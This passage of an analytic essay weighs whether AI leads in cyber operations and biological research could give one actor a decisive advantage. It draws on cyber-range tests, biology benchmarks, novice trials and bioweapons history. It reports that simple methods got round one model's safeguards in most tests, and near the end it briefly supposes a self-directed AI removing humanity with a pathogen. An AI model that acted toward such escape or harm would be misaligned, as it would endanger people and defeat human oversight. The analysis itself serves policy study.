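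Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai considered the model so capable that it delayed releasing the parameters by two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. Fasano and colleagues wrote at the end of September that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". By their account, Anthropic's head start over models that anyone can run lasted less than six months. They also found that simple methods could get round GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

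Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and an independent measurement is less dramatic. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch's index. Counted back from August, that is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore do the same kinds of things as Mythos Preview, but less well. Barry's figure also gives no sign that the gap has shrunk since AISI's July estimate, although the two use different tests.

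On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

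Of the published test results, this is the closest to winner-take-all. Between two generations of models from the same company, the success rate rose from zero to 100%, as one would expect if Hirshleifer's decisiveness parameter were very high. But the network did not change while the models attacked it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was responding, some standard Windows protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. A defender with the same model could also have searched the network for weaknesses beforehand. AISI has not yet reported results for other companies' models on this range, so OpenAI's lead over them is unknown.

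### From breaking in to getting one's way

A state that kept such a model to itself would still have to find a way to use break-ins to make other states comply. Buchanan distinguishes signalling, in which a state threatens its opponent to change how it behaves, from shaping, in which it quietly changes the situation in its own favour, like a card player stealing a card or stacking the deck. He thinks cyber operations suit shaping, and that Mythos has not changed this. A government that knew of many software flaws that others did not would mostly want to use them for espionage, or to get inside systems it might need later, and it would avoid drawing attention.

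A cyber threat tends to defeat itself because the attacker has to reveal something about what it can do to be believed, and the victim then knows where to look. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang et al., 2026) calls this the signalling paradox and lists it among the reasons cyber weapons have had so little coercive force. Nuclear threats don't have this problem, because an enemy that knows exactly what a missile can do still can't stop it.

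Cyberattacks have also had limited effects in war. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it launched cyberattacks on communications and energy networks, but the disruption was limited and Ukraine recovered quickly. Bahrami and colleagues find that cyberattacks helped on the battlefield only when the attacker was already far stronger, and then only in support of other forces. In the American operation in Venezuela, Caracas briefly lost power as the troops came in, but special forces still had to carry out the main part of the operation. Lohn likewise describes the financial damage from cyberattacks as substantial and the military effects as "more muted". He adds that judging cyber operations by their destructive effects may understate what a state gains from years of stealing information.

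But Lohn wrote a year before Mythos Preview, and people planned and ran nearly all the operations in this record themselves. Bahrami and colleagues argue that human limits explain the record, because skilled teams can prepare only so many attacks and need time to replace the tools they use up. With enough automation, an attacker might disable systems faster than the victim could restore them.

Damage that is reversible in each case could become lasting overall if attacks come fast enough. The number of systems down at any time is roughly the number disabled each day multiplied by the days each takes to restore. If an attacker disables 10 systems a day and each takes half a day to repair, about 5 are down. At 200 a day, with the same repair time, about 100 are down for as long as the attack continues. Every attack gives the defenders evidence, so the attacker would need a constant supply of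 new ways in. Defenders can also automate their repairs. The argument is therefore strongest when only one side has the new tools. Nobody has demonstrated such a campaign in a war.

Buchanan also leaves open the possibility that models at this level could physically damage power stations or factories. An automated Russian attack on Ukraine's electricity grid in 2016 cut the power for only about an hour, but he thinks Mythos or its successor might be more effective. Recent AI-assisted attacks have caused smaller disruptions. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reported that the Department for Work and Pensions lost some of its online services for days. Such an outage is serious for people who depend on those services, but a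 government can withstand it without giving in to the attacker.

### The limited sense in which cyber is winner-take-all

Cyber operations come closer to meeting the timing condition for a decisive lead than to meeting any of the other three. Breaking into a network is a well-defined computational problem, and Fearon allowed that results could come quickly for problems of that kind. Even an eleven-week lead is long compared with test runs that take hours. Real operations would take longer because an attacker has to choose its targets and avoid discovery, but it could still do a great deal in a few months.

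Rivals' ability to defend themselves depends on the target. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender, and concluded that AI would strengthen some of each. Attackers choose the time and need only one success, while defenders design the network, can monitor it and can prepare to recover. Some of the best precautions, such as separating the computers that run machinery from the office network, need no AI. Many organisations have not taken them, so a leader in AI would find plenty of easy targets, though not necessarily the ones that would decide a conflict.

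The condition about retaliation fails against a nuclear power. Bahrami and colleagues quote the cyberwar scholar Martin Libicki's statement that cyberwar "cannot disarm or destroy the enemy". A country whose banks and power stations have stopped working can still retaliate with its nuclear-armed submarines. To prevent that, an attacker would have to disable the systems that control nuclear weapons, and AISI's tests on simulated company networks provide no evidence that any model could do so.

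Most of the gain also disappears with time. Once everyone has installed a patch, no one can exploit the flaw, and rivals soon have models that can search for others. The main exception is secret access, because a leader that had entered thousands of systems during its cyber lead might remain inside some of them after the original flaws were fixed. If some of these belonged to a rival's AI laboratories, the leader could copy or sabotage their work and so extend its lead in AI. That is the most plausible route from cyber operations to a decisive advantage, though the rival would have to miss the intrusion for a long time.

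Cyber is therefore winner-take-all at the level of a single flaw and the machines that contain it. The only side that knows about a flaw has the whole advantage on those machines, but can lose it within days of a repair. During a lead of a few months, the leader could win thousands of these small contests, stealing secrets and doing very expensive damage. To keep a major power weakened, it would have to continue winning them with each new generation of models, while its opponent had strong reasons to repair its systems in between.

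## How AI could come to lead biological research

A biologist who changes a gene may wait weeks for cells to grow, or months for an animal to fall ill or recover. The conversion time is therefore usually much longer in biology than in cyber operations. How far ahead the best AI puts its owner depends on whether it speeds up the slow parts of research as well as the fast ones.

### Where AI helps in the research cycle

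Biologists often describe research as a cycle. They choose a question, design an experiment, build what it needs, run the test and learn from the result, which suggests the next question.

AI helps researchers choose a question mainly by reading. A model can scan thousands of papers, or millions of DNA sequences, and point out oddities that nobody had time to notice. Deciding which of them deserves two years and a million dollars is harder. Biologists at SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risk, tried OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model gave experts meaningful help but still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited.

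AI has had its best-known success in design. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape in minutes, while measuring it in a laboratory might take months. Someone still has to make the protein to check the prediction.

Building is slower because people have to obtain materials, keep cells alive and get equipment to work, and they learn much of this by doing it rather than reading about it. Better software also doesn't make cells grow faster. Some bacteria divide every twenty minutes, while human cells in a dish typically take about a day.

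Testing can be slower still. A drug trial that measures patients' health after two years lasts at least two years. AI can help researchers choose the patients and read the scans. It might also find an early sign in the blood that predicts the outcome, but researchers would first need long trials to show that the sign was reliable.

The last step, learning from the result, is mostly data analysis, and AI can do a lot of it quickly. A mistake here wastes the next round of cells and animals.

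### A fast step in a slow cycle

Suppose one round of research takes 20 weeks: two to choose the question, two for design, four for building, ten for testing and two for analysis. If AI makes design ten times faster, the round takes 18.2 weeks, only 9% less.

| What AI speeds up | Length of one round | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 weeks | 1.0 |
| Design, tenfold | 18.2 weeks | 1.1 |
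| Question, design and analysis, tenfold | 14.6 weeks | 1.4 |
| Question, design and analysis, to no time at all | 14 weeks | 1.4 |
| Testing alone, tenfold | 11 weeks | 1.8 |

Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s, the whole becomes faster by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

In the example, thinking and analysis take 30% of the time, so f is 0.3 and S can never exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.4, even if a superintelligence did all of the thinking instantly. The value of f varies a lot between fields. It is close to 1 for a search through existing DNA databases, where the gain could be enormous, but tiny for a long clinical trial.

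The example leaves out the most important thing AI might do, which is to raise the share of experiments worth running. If a project used to need five rounds of 20 weeks and better choices cut that to two rounds of 14.6 weeks, it would take 29 weeks instead of 100, even though the time saved per round is the same as in the example. Similarly, if a laboratory can test 20 candidate molecules and one in a hundred works, its chance of finding at least one is 18%. If one in ten of a model's picks works, the chance rises to 88%. The most important evidence is therefore on whether AI can predict what will work in the laboratory.

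### What models know, and how reliably

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures the ability to give practical advice that a virologist might want from an experienced colleague when an experiment goes wrong. SecureBio, which developed the test, says its 322 questions, some with images, leave out openly hazardous material. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks scores over time, lists scores of 35% for OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, 44% for o3 from April 2025 and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. SecureBio measured 52% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Both outscored every human expert who had taken the test.

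*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts averaged only about 22%. That score understates the experts' ability, because each question presents 4 to 10 statements and gives credit only to someone who picks out every correct one. If errors are independent, a person who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time will get all five right on 24% of five-statement questions. At 88% per statement, the figure is 53%. The models are ahead, but the gap between 75% and 88% per statement reflects their lead better than the gap between overall scores of 22% and 54%. The experts also had just 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues.

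Anthropic built BioMysteryBench to test data analysis, whereas VCT tests advice. *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 questions that specialists wrote about real datasets, such as which organ a set of cells came from or which gene a researcher had switched off. The model can download tools and consult public databases, and it is graded only on its final answer. Up to five experts tried each question. Seventy-six questions were solved by at least one expert, and the other 23 by none.

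Claude Mythos Preview correctly answered 30% of the 23 questions that nobody on the five-person panel could solve. On the 76 that people could solve, it scored 82.6%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*. The 30% is impressive because the answers came from laboratory or clinical records rather than anyone's opinion. But the panel was small, and a sixth person might have solved some of the hard questions.

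Reliability is a bigger problem. Each model tried every question five times. Of the ordinary questions that Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% in at least four of the five attempts. Of the hard questions it solved at least once, it solved only 44% that consistently, and another 44% just once or twice. A scientist working on a new problem has no answer key, so if she gets three different answers from five attempts, she has to run experiments to find out which is right, if any. She may also get no warning that an answer is unreliable. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), an independent ranking, found that models overwhelmingly gave confident wrong answers rather than indicating uncertainty.

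### Novices on paper and at the bench

Two experiments published in February 2026 measured how much uplift AI gives novices in biology, and they reached very different results.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave novices questions from eight biology benchmarks. Ten people without a science background worked through many written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did longer computing tasks, usually one each, with or without AI. They had ample time, up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

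With AI, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) with and without AI. On VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, a little above the experts. Expert scores existed for three other tests. Novices with AI beat the experts on two of them and lost on the third, which covered molecular biology.

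On most tests, though, the best model working alone outscored novices using AI. In molecular biology, the model scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. AI gave no uplift on one task, for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. People without AI scored 58.2% on it, compared with 53.4% for those with AI. Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of AI's usual benefit comes from finding the right information, although a missing instruction and some refusals by the models make that result harder to interpret.

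The other experiment took place in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 people for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. None had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks modelled on making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. The people judging the samples did not know who had used AI.

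The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favorable to AI would occur by chance about three times in four.

People with AI did better on some of the more detailed measures. In the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and those with AI finished about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have helped considerably or even slightly reduced novices' chance of success, but it almost certainly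 did not multiply their success by ten.

The trial was also too small given how few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and experts and forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. A true improvement from 6.6% to about 12% would have produced a statistically significant result only about a third of the time.

### Why the two results differ

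Both experiments used models of roughly the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the models do not explain the difference. One explanation is that experts write benchmark questions and include the right terms and relevant details, while a novice at a bench may not know which details matter or notice that an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues found that models often suggested incorrect materials. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner than those without it, but they ordered the correct items at about the same rate.

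Lab work also requires manual skill and a trained eye. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Participants with AI thought it less useful by the end of the trial than they had near the start, while those without it came to believe more strongly that it would have helped them.

Each unreliable step also lowers the chance of finishing a long project. Suppose a project has ten steps and a novice has a 75% chance of getting through each one. The chance of finishing is 0.75^10, or 5.6%. If AI raises the chance to 95% for three of the steps, because they depend mostly on knowledge, the chance of finishing is still only 11%. The same help would look very effective on a written test covering just those three steps, but a trial of 153 people could easily miss the increase in finished projects.

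Models from 2026 have more knowledge than those in the trial, and people have had more practice using AI. The best VCT score rose by about ten percentage points in the year after the trial began. But o3 already scored twice as high as the experts during the trial, and that did little for the novices, so another ten points may not help them much either. Cameras that film the bench, or better instruction from the models, might help more. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

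A state or company trying to lead biological research would employ trained scientists, not beginners. Trained scientists may gain more from an AI model because they know what to ask and can catch many of its errors. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be why their results look worse than reports of AI working with experienced researchers. Most of those reports lack randomised comparison groups, so a trial of professionals doing laboratory work would be much better evidence about who could get ahead.

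### Robots in place of hands

Automated laboratories, where robots handle the samples and software decides what to do next, might remove the need for hands-on skill. *The Insider*, a Russian news outlet, writes in *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* that Anthropic has opened a laboratory near San Francisco where it is studying whether AI can run robots with little human involvement. Anthropic says that human scientists currently perform all of the work there, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026).

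*BioMARS 2.0* (2026) presents a "robotic biologist" meant to plan and adapt experiments. One part of its evaluation again tested only written plans, with experts confirming scores for 376 plans covering 47 tasks. The trial by Hong and colleagues is a good reason to look at the results in cells as well.

Even perfect robots would have to wait for things to grow or react. Suppose that, of the 14 weeks of building and testing in the 20-week round, five are hands-on work and nine are this kind of waiting. Robots working day and night might do the hands-on work in under two weeks. If the thinking were also ten times faster, the round would take about 11 weeks, including the nine weeks of waiting.

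Robots would do more by running many experiments at once. The laboratory that could test 20 candidates had an 88% chance of success when a good model raised the hit rate to one in ten. Without the model, the hit rate would be one in a hundred, but a laboratory that could test 200 candidates would still have an 87% chance. In this example, testing ten times as many candidates helps about as much as raising the hit rate tenfold. A rival with weaker AI could therefore make up some of the difference by building more laboratories, which any rich country knows how to do.

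### The disputed enzyme

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI agents had discovered a new enzyme system. The company writes in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its scientists gave the agents "only high-level direction". CRISPR is a feature of bacterial DNA that became the basis of modern gene editing.

Scientists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for new examples of a type of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search, collected 3,500 such enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic says this kind of analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

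A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had already found essentially the same thing and had been studying it for four years. He had also been sharing the unpublished work with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). *The Insider* adds that he had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes, and worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them.

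Nobody outside the company can easily check this, but the match could have arisen without a leak. Mestre's group had analysed data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says Claude found on its own, and two groups that study the same data closely may well see the same pattern. To measure Claude's contribution properly, someone would have to repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded anything, and give a human team the same instructions, data and time. Even that would not show how much credit belongs to the people who chose the enzyme family and wrote the prompt.

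It is also unclear how much there is to share. Anthropic does not yet know what the enzyme system does. The fast part of the project took 21 hours, but finding out the system's function will require experiments. No peer-reviewed journal has published the work, and the geneticist Aaron Engelhart told Scripps News that the results do not demonstrate gene editing.

If Anthropic's account is right, a small academic group had a head start of years on an unpublished finding, and a newcomer with enough AI caught up in less than a day of searching. This suggests that a lead in biology could be hard to keep, since AI may help latecomers at least as much as leaders wherever both have access to the underlying data.

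### What one actor could keep to itself

Private data are probably the hardest thing for a rival to copy. A drug company's failed experiments or a national health service's patient records contain measurements that nobody can obtain by reasoning alone. A rival with better AI may need fewer measurements, but it still needs the equipment and time to make them. Such data are usually narrow, though, so millions of results on one class of drug are of little use for studying crops or another disease.

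AI companies may also come to hold other people's secrets, since scientists like Mestre routinely paste unpublished work into the companies' models. A company willing to exploit this would see what thousands of laboratories were working on. It would also quickly lose those laboratories as customers if they found out. Mestre is closing his projects with Claude and moving to other companies' models on suspicion alone.

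An automated laboratory is easier to copy than a dataset, but it can stay secret for a while. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's laboratory had been running since the spring by the time the company confirmed its existence to TechCrunch in September. Such secrecy might give a laboratory's owner a lead of several months, though rivals can buy similar robots once they know that doing so is worthwhile.

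Computing power matters less for using AI in biology than for training it. If all 950 agents ran for the full 21 hours, the enzyme search took about 20,000 agent-hours. Vals AI paid roughly $2.50 an hour to run GPT-6.1 Sol on BioMysteryBench and $10 an hour for Claude Sonnet 5.5. At those prices, the search would have cost between $50,000 and $200,000. This is a rough estimate, but many universities could afford it. Far fewer organisations could train such a model, so a company that has one could try to keep others from using it.

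Developers already restrict access for safety reasons. Anthropic warns on its page for *Claude Mythos 5.2* that making models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available "comes with risks". OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. By 9 July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described a worldwide launch, with safeguards to match OpenAI's "High" rating of the model's biological and chemical risk. The first users therefore had a head start of about two weeks. A developer could keep a version without safeguards for its own scientists much longer, and they would meet fewer refusals than its customers.

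The value of a lead in this kind of knowledge depends on what rivals can use instead. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places Beam, another developer's model, among the best on VCT. The developer reported this result itself and left out every question with images, so it is only weak evidence that such a lead would be hard to keep.

BioMysteryBench allows a better comparison. In early November, Vals AI ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 81.1%. Google, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot each had a model within nine points of it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which anyone can download, scored 72.6%. Mythos Preview's two results from April combine to about 70%, so an open-weight model roughly matched it within three months, as far as scores from different set-ups can be compared. Vals AI counts refusals as failures, so its scores may understate what the more heavily guarded models can do.

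Specialised biology models have not stayed exclusive for long either. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it withheld the code and parameters. Other groups released comparable models, Chai-1 in September and Boltz-1 in November, and DeepMind began sharing AlphaFold 3's code and parameters with academics in November. The other groups caught up quickly partly because the main training data, a worldwide archive of protein structures, had been public for decades.

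### Whether biotechnology is a winner-take-all race

Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, and the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology have both described biotechnology as a race whose winner may keep the lead permanently. The commission, which Congress set up, warned in April 2025 that biotechnology would have a "ChatGPT moment" and that the United States would never catch up if China got there first.

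For one actor to gain a decisive advantage, its lead would have to compound. Better models would choose better experiments, and the results would become private training data for still better models. That could happen, but each round includes laboratory work, which takes time. If every round adds 10% to a lead and takes two months, the lead grows by 77% in a year. If a round takes six months, the lead grows by 21%, and rivals have half a year to react between rounds. This process could produce a runaway lead in a field where most of the work is computation, but almost certainly not in medicine.

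The comparison with ChatGPT also weakens the commission's conclusion. OpenAI was first, releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, but less than four years later several companies, some of them Chinese, have models close to OpenAI's best.

Biological knowledge is hard to contain. Scientists build careers on publishing, move between countries and learn a lot just from hearing that something is possible. A company can keep a discovery secret, but if it wants a patent it must publish how the invention works. If a government ordered its laboratories to stop publishing, they would lose outside criticism and many of their foreign colleagues, while thousands of capable groups elsewhere kept sharing results.

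The commission's case is stronger if winning means dominating an industry. Factories, trained workers, regulatory approvals and long-term supplier contracts take years to put in place, and a country that lost them could not restore them by downloading a model. Its customers might depend on a rival for essential medicines for a decade. AI would contribute to such a lead, but a country could also gain one with ordinary models and heavy, long-term investment.

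## Whether a biological lead could be used to defeat or coerce rivals

The knowledge that lets a country lead in biology can help it make weapons as well as better medicines. Several governments ran large biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, but none used its programme to force a major power to concede. The weapons had serious drawbacks, and the secrecy around them made them less effective as threats. AI would have to overcome both problems for a biological lead to become decisive.

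### Why states have gained so little from these weapons

The political scientist Gregory Koblentz (2004), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, gives four main drawbacks of biological weapons. People fall ill days after an attack, and the weather affects how many fall ill. The pathogen may also infect the attacker's own troops and contaminate land the attacker wants to occupy.

Koblentz argues that careful planning could reduce most of these problems, and that an aggressor might use biological weapons to support a conventional invasion. He thinks these weapons appeal mainly to states that want to overturn the existing order, because an attacker can choose when to strike and prepare its own defences first.

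A state that wants to win by threats has a harder problem, which also weakens cyber threats. If it reveals enough about its weapon to be believed, the other side can stockpile vaccines and drugs, hand out masks and watch its hospitals for early cases. Koblentz quotes the political scientist Robert Pape as saying that military strategies that depend on surprise "have no coercive value".

A state cannot deter rivals with a threat it keeps secret. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq held back a reserve of missiles with chemical and biological warheads. Their commanders had permission to launch if a nuclear weapon struck Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership, but Israel and the United States learned of this plan only in 1995. In the late 1960s, North Korea reportedly acted more aggressively because its leaders believed their new chemical and biological weapons would deter the United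 States, but the Americans did not know about the weapons and responded forcefully.

Susan Martin, another political scientist, agrees that biological weapons suit the battlefield badly but thinks they could still deter attacks. She argues that a state can deter an attack without being certain it could retaliate, since even a 10% chance of losing a million citizens is a good reason to leave a neighbour alone. She expects the weapons to let small states hold off great powers, much as nuclear weapons have. Koblentz replies that a nuclear power knows what its warheads will do and that nobody can stop their effects. A state that retaliated with disease could not choose the time or place as freely as an attacker could, and its enemy might have medicines ready. In Rorotoko's *Living Weapons* (2009), he complains that the label "weapons of mass destruction" has hidden such differences.

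On either view, biological weapons would do little for a state seeking a decisive advantage. On Martin's view they protect weaker actors from stronger ones, and on Koblentz's they are too unreliable to base a threat on.

### What the United States gave up and the Soviet Union kept

On 25 November 1969 the United States renounced biological weapons, including those meant to incapacitate rather than kill. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) said they had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He limited future work to defence, such as immunisation. The formal order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (Office of the Historian, 1969), required officials to replace the joint term "chemical and biological warfare" with separate references to a chemical warfare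 programme and a biological research programme.

Another reason the United States gave up biological weapons was that it expected other countries to gain more from them. According to Koblentz, officials had concluded that the weapons were destructive and relatively easy to obtain, and might therefore spread to many countries. The United States already had nuclear weapons for destroying cities and deterring attacks, so biological weapons added little to its power, but they would add much more to the power of a weaker country.

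The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but allows research and defensive work, and it has no inspection system. Negotiators spent years trying to add one. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, saying the proposed inspections were too weak to catch violators but intrusive enough to expose military and commercial secrets. Much of the equipment a weapons programme needs is also used in vaccine factories and university laboratories, so inspectors have few unmistakable signs to look for.

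The Soviet Union greatly expanded its own programme soon after the American decision and kept it going in breach of the Convention. The programme had a higher security classification than Soviet nuclear weapons. According to Richard Moulange in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Soviet leaders meant to use the weapons in a large-scale war with the United States, possibly in response to a nuclear attack. Moulange works on AI and biological risk at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute.

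The Soviet programme is the closest historical case to a large, secret lead in biological weapons, and it shows that such a lead may bring little in peacetime. Western governments learned the programme's true size only in the 1990s, with the help of scientists who had defected, so fear of it could hardly have led them to make concessions before then. The weapons might have mattered in a world war, but both sides would also have had nuclear weapons.

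Secrecy also made the Soviet programme hard for its own government to control. In May 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev signed a secret decree meant to end the weapons work at Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that did much of it. Koblentz recounts how its head, General Yury Kalinin, inserted a loophole that let funding continue and then kept the decree from the directors of his institutes. The American ambassador at the time thought the Kremlin's leaders probably did not know everything that was happening. The committee overseeing South Africa's secret programme, which ran from 1981 to 1993, approved large sums for work it did not understand, and the programme's managers enriched themselves. A president who ordered a secret biological programme to dominate other countries might therefore come to depend on a few people whom nobody could check.

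### If only one side had protection

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon names three things that hold states back from using biological weapons: fear of retaliation in kind, arms control, and operational obstacles, such as the difficulty of keeping their own people from getting sick. He adds that scholars don't agree on why states have used these weapons so rarely. If the operational obstacles matter most, AI could remove them for one country but not for the others.

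A country whose AI allowed it to develop vaccines and treatments years before anyone else could protect its own population against a disease and then threaten to release it. Rivals would have no defence, so the country could offer them the medicine in return for obedience and withhold it from anyone who tried to rebuild an army. Aschenbrenner mentioned this weapon in passing, and it comes closer than any other biological weapon to a decisive advantage as Bostrom defined it.

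Older literature supports part of the argument. Koblentz points out that aggressors can prepare for the disease they intend to use and for the retaliation they expect. By his figures, a new vaccine against a biological weapon typically took eight to ten years to develop, while the weapon took two or three. A defender who began work on a vaccine only after learning of the weapon would therefore be years too late. If AI shortened vaccine development for the leader alone, the leader could be safe while its rivals were still developing a vaccine.

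A country that develops a vaccine must also get people to take it. In December 2002, before the invasion of Iraq, the United States began vaccinating soldiers, health officials and medical workers against smallpox. The armed forces, which could order soldiers to be vaccinated, vaccinated more than 500,000 people. The civilian campaign had to convince people that they needed the vaccine. It aimed for 440,000 people and had reached fewer than 40,000 by late 2003, about 9% of its goal.

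Even a very successful vaccination campaign leaves many people exposed. In a country of 100 million, suppose 90 million people take a vaccine that works for 95% of them. That protects 85.5 million and leaves 14.5 million at risk. If the disease infected half of those at risk and killed a tenth of those infected, 725,000 citizens would die. The disease might also change as it spread, making the vaccine less effective. A ruler indifferent to his people's lives might accept these deaths, but he would still need his hospitals, power stations and army to keep working.

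A campaign on that scale could not stay secret. Factories would have to make the doses, regulators and doctors would ask what was in them, and tens of millions of people would know they had received something. Even if the government called it routine public health, foreign intelligence services would want to know why a country was protecting everyone against a disease that nobody had, and their scientists could study the vaccine if they obtained a single dose. Rivals would then have months to copy the vaccine, prepare other defences or threaten war. A leading country could avoid this by protecting only its armed forces and officials, which the American figures suggest it could do fairly easily, but it would be putting the rest of its population at risk.

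The leader might instead skip vaccination and rely on AI to produce medicines quickly once the disease was spreading. That plan would be easier to hide. But the leader's citizens would have no protection while factories made the first doses, and the country's safety would depend on a response the leader had never tried at full scale.

Allies and trade would also make a biological attack on rivals harder to carry out. A country with a global lead in AI would probably have soldiers, students and businesspeople all over the world, and its factories would depend on foreign suppliers. If it protected its allies as well as its own people, many more people would know about the plan. If it didn't, it would be preparing to let its allies die, and they would have strong reason to change sides once they found out. The United States and China could each do enormous damage to the other's economy without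 weapons, but each would lose customers and supplies if the other collapsed.

### Whether an attacker could stay hidden

Biological attacks can be hard to trace. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released biological agents about a dozen times, and nobody noticed until its leaders stood trial years later, partly because the attempts had failed. In 2001 someone sent letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, killing five people. The FBI took years to conclude that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at a government biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Moulange notes that nobody has shown this with total confidence.

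Anonymity would be of limited use to a state seeking dominance, though. A government that hides its part in an attack cannot demand anything in return for stopping, so it can weaken a rival but not coerce it. Such a state would also find it much harder to stay hidden than Ivins or the cult did. If a new disease devastated every major country except the one that had just vaccinated its population, people would suspect that country even without laboratory evidence.

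Suspicion of a biological attack might be enough to start a war between nuclear powers. Because disease works slowly, the leaders of the affected country would probably have days or weeks to decide how to respond, and vaccinating its own people would not protect the attacker from nuclear retaliation. The leaders might also blame the wrong country. Koblentz warns of a "catalytic war", in which a third party secretly provokes two states into fighting each other. This might benefit a country that stayed out of the war, but the third party could not control how the war went.

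The argument for one-sided protection is more convincing when the target has no nuclear weapons or strong allies. The leader would have less to fear from retaliation, and the target might be unable to catch up in medicine. But a state that far ahead would probably have better options. Fearon accepts that an AI leader could use improved conventional forces against such countries, and an army can occupy a capital without putting the invader's population at risk.

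A weapon that infected only certain groups of people would avoid the need for mass vaccination. Fearon treats it as a real risk but doubts it would work well, because human genes vary so much and immune systems are so complex. People of different nations also intermarry, travel and share most of their ancestry, so nationality would be a very poor predictor of who fell ill.

An AI system acting for itself would be the attacker least exposed to its own biological weapon, since it has no body to infect. It would still depend on the people who run power stations, repair data centres and make chips, unless robots could replace them. Such a system might aim to remove people rather than control them, in which case it would not need to threaten or bargain with them. Moulange is sceptical of stories in which a superintelligence secretly infects everyone and then kills them all at once, although he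 thinks it would be a mistake to rule out anything of the kind. For now, the scenario assumes AI abilities that nobody has demonstrated and an economy that can run without people.

### AI in the hands of weaker actors

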